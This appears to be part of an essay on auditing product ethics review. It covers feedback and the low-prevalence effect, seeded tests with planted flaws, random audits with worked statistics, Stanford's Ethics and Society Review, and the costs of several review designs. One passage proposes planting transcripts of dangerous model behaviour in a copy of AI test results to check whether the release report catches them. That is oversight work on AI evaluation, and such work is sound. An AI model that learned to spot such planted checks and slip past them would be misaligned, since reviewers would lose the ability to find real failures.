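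The evidence that rarity also makes ethics reviewers miss dangerous projects is weaker than it looks, because the effect of rarity depends on feedback. In *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin lesions, rarity made people more reluctant to report a target when they learned after each image whether they had been right. The effect disappeared without that feedback. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* notes that rarity can push judgments in either direction, and cites Levari and colleagues for the finding that it can make people more willing to report a target.

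Ethics reviewers get hardly any feedback, so they may behave more like Levari's participants and object to harmless projects more often as serious flaws become rare. But those participants were only playing the role of reviewers, without pressure from a product manager waiting for an answer. An organization can find out which way its own reviewers err only by testing them with both flawed and sound projects.

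Feedback from the tests could change how reviewers decide. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* describes experiments in which a short run of frequent targets with feedback made people more willing to report targets, even after the run ended. A company probably wouldn't insert enough flawed test cases to do this. In the earlier triage example, people read 2,000 projects a year, of which 160 have a serious problem. Adding 50 flawed test cases would raise the share with a serious problem from 8 percent to about 10 percent. The tests would be useful mainly for measuring how well the review works, though they might also make reviewers more alert.

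### How to run a seeded test

The easiest way to write a realistic flaw is to change one thing in a real, sound project. Suppose the homework app's company once approved a weekly summary of each student's work. In the seeded version, the summary also lists when and where the student logged in, and it goes to every adult on the family account. Neither detail looks alarming alone, but a reviewer who considers them together should see that a violent parent could use the summary to find a child who has moved away. The original version can go through the same review under another name. If the reviewers also object to it, they may be objecting to anything that involves families.

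Past incidents are another good source of flaws, because nobody can dismiss them as far-fetched. Before the test, several people who don't work on the review should agree that the flaw is serious and that the form contains enough information to find it. If they disagree, as British committees did about opt-out consent, they should leave the case out of the score and keep it for discussion. People should write at least some of the flaws, because if a language model writes them all and the review tool uses a related model, both may miss the same dangers.

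Reviewers should know that tests take place, but not which cases are tests. A real team has to submit each test case in its own name, since an application from an unknown department would reveal the test. The test coordinator shouldn't report to the head of the review, who would look better if the cases were easy. The coordinator also has to keep old test cases out of the tool's instructions and training data. Otherwise the tool's score may rise only because it was given the answers.

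The score should cover reviewers' reasons as well as their verdicts. In Goldman and Katz's experiment, boards withheld approval for widely varying reasons. If reviewers stop 40 of 50 flawed projects but identify the flaw in only 30, their detection rate is 60 percent. A question that would have exposed the flaw should count as a success if the reviewer holds the project until she gets an answer, so the coordinator needs to prepare answers in advance. For each miss, the coordinator should record whether the triage tool missed the flaw, the reviewer missed it, or a manager overruled the reviewer, because each problem needs a different fix.

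In an airport screening test, the bomb exists only on a screen, so a miss harms nobody, but in a company, somebody might start building a test feature that reviewers approved by mistake. The coordinator therefore keeps a confidential list of test cases, and the release system blocks anything on it. The submitting team writes no code and recruits no participants, and the coordinator reveals the test as soon as the review reaches a decision. To test an AI release review, assessors could add a few transcripts of dangerous behavior to a copy of the test results, check whether the final report mentions them, and remove them before executives decide whether to release the model.

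A seeded test takes time that reviewers could have spent on real projects, and it creates resentment if managers use it to punish individuals. It also measures only whether reviewers catch the kinds of flaws that somebody thought to plant.

### Seeded tests compared with random audits

In a random audit, experts re-examine in depth a random sample of real projects that passed the review. They can find problems that nobody thought of planting, but when serious flaws are rare they need a very large sample. In the triage example, the tool cleared 18,000 projects, including 40 with a serious problem. An audit of 500 would include 1.1 of those 40 on average. Even auditors who never miss a flaw would find nothing with a probability of about (1 − 500/18,000)⁴⁰, or 32 percent.

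Finding no flawed projects in a sample of 500 would also be consistent with about 100 flawed ones among the 18,000. The auditors would need to examine about 1,300 projects to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of the 40 flawed projects.

Suppose the company sends 50 seeded cases through the same tool, and the tool catches 40 of them, or 80 percent. The 95 percent margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50), or about 11 percentage points, so the true detection rate for flaws like these is probably between 69 and 91 percent. That is precise enough to show whether the tool is a rubber stamp, but not to choose between two tools that catch 80 and 75 percent. With 200 cases, the margin would be about 5.5 points.

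The company learns more about the tool's detection rate from the 50 cases than from the 500 audits, probably with less work. It can't use the 50 cases to work out how many flawed projects it is launching, because that also depends on how many flawed projects teams submit.

Audits are much more useful when they sample unusual projects more heavily. Suppose 20 of the 40 flawed projects are among the 1,000 that least resemble the company's past work. An audit of 500 of those 1,000 would include ten flawed projects on average, nine times as many as an audit of 500 drawn from all projects. A company should still choose some projects entirely at random, in case its idea of what looks unusual is wrong. It can use whatever the auditors find in the next round of seeded cases.

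### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

A tool could do well on both tests without anyone deliberating. An organization that wants people to keep noticing new kinds of harm has to give them chances to practice, and Stanford University runs one of the best-documented attempts to do this. Since 2020, its Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) has withheld grants until researchers complete an Ethics and Society Review, which covers the harm to society that IRBs should leave out under the Common Rule.

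Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), who include the review's founders, describe the process in *ESR*. Researchers write a page or more about their project's risks and the design decisions that will reduce them. At least two faculty members from different fields comment on each proposal, and the panel meets to discuss the most worrying ones. The researchers behind those proposals must then respond, and the discussion continues until the panel is satisfied. The panel can recommend against funding, but the funder decides.

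In the first year, the panel reviewed 41 proposals and asked for a response on 16, including all six of the large ones. It eventually supported all 41. Although a 100 percent approval rate is suspicious, other figures suggest that the panel did some work. In 26 of the 35 smaller proposals, it raised a risk that the researchers hadn't mentioned. In a survey, 58 percent of respondents said that the process had influenced their project's design, as did 67 percent of those who had to respond to the panel.

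The evidence is thin in places. *Ethics and society review*, the published version, gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 37 to 77 percent for the 58 percent figure. The survey had no comparison group and got no answer from 12 of the 35 smaller projects, and some researchers had applied partly because of the review. When interviewers asked 16 researchers for details, four could name a concrete change. In one of these cases, the team considered rebuilding its whole project around privacy. Another researcher said the panel's points had come too late because the data collection was already finished. An evaluation in the first year also couldn't show whether researchers kept their promises, and the ICLR results are a reason to check whether they do.

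Some of the promises were modest. One team wanted to build sensors that detect stress at work, which an oppressive employer could misuse. After discussions with a chair of the panel, the team agreed that its papers would explain the privacy protections. That might influence other engineers, but it wouldn't prevent an employer from misusing the sensors.

The prospect of facing the panel may have mattered as much as its comments. One engineer said the team had set aside two hours to think of bad uses for its technology, to avoid being embarrassed in front of the reviewers. It is unclear whether people would feel the same embarrassment in front of a language model.

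By November 2024, the review had covered more than 160 proposals and 250 researchers, according to Stanford HAI (2024). Bias came up in 80 percent of HAI's projects and deliberate misuse in 61 percent. Software could easily prompt every team to address risks this common, leaving the panel more time for unusual ones. But a company with 20,000 projects a year couldn't have two professors review and discuss each one.

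### What it costs to keep people deliberating

A company could adopt parts of this approach. The table gives invented figures for what five designs might cost the company in the triage example.

| Design | Assumption | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| Tool asks teams questions | 20 minutes for each of 20,000 projects | 6,667 |
| Random cases go to full discussion | 5 people for 1 hour on 360 of the 18,000 cleared projects | 1,800 |
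| Reviewers independent of product teams | 30 extra minutes to learn about each of 2,000 projects | 1,000 |
| Outside members | 2 people for 2 hours on the same 360 projects | 1,440 |
| Appeals | 3 people for 2 hours on 200 appeals | 1,200 |

Questions such as "Who could this message hurt?" leave the thinking to the team, while a "low risk" rating makes it easy to stop thinking. In this example, the questions cost the most, though they look cheap because no department pays for the time they take. They also don't block anything, and a hurried team can have a model write the answers. Stanford's researchers wanted more specific questions and examples, though one of them worried that the statements would become "template-y". A company could keep the cost down by asking two or three project-specific questions and having a person read the answers for riskier projects.

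Sending random cases to a full discussion would catch very few flawed projects. The 360 projects would include, on average, 0.8 of the 40 flawed ones. But reviewers would keep practicing on ordinary projects, and if they write down their judgment before seeing the tool's report, the company can compare the two. Managers will be tempted to cancel these discussions because most will end with everyone agreeing that the project is fine.

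Independent reviewers don't depend on the product team for their pay or promotion, so they can object more freely. But they know less about the product, and a team may treat them as outsiders to get past. Stanford partly addressed this by keeping the panel's first comments anonymous and having its chairs deal with the researchers afterwards, to avoid conflict between colleagues. Direct conversation also seems to help. At the OHRP and FDA webinar, the sociologist Laura Stark said that in her interviews, the IRB members who spoke to researchers in person had been more successful.

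Outside members may notice what employees take for granted, but a seat on the board doesn't ensure that they will. Tumilty, Young and colleagues (2025) reviewed 38 studies in *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research on Research Ethics Board Membership*. Members from outside the institution and outside science often concentrated on the consent form and relied on the scientists for everything else. In one study, such members saw themselves as lacking expertise, whereas people on community advisory boards saw themselves as experts on their own communities. The review found little evidence on which mix of members works best. A company would probably get more from an outsider with a specific job. For example, it could ask a school counselor how students would react to the cartoon tutor's messages. It would have to pay her and trust her with unreleased products.

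Appeals let someone correct a mistaken decision. At Stanford, the panel asked a team studying sea levels how it would share its findings with nearby indigenous communities. The researchers replied that living near the ice didn't expose a community to more sea level rise, and the panel accepted this. If the question had been a required field on a form, they might have invented an answer.

In most companies, the teams most likely to appeal are those whose projects the review has stopped. If only they can appeal, the company will re-examine mistaken rejections but not mistaken clearances, which will make the review more lenient over time. Employees should therefore be able to appeal clearances too, with the launch on hold until someone outside the product team has answered. Some will use this to settle scores or delay a rival's project, so the company needs a short deadline for the answer.
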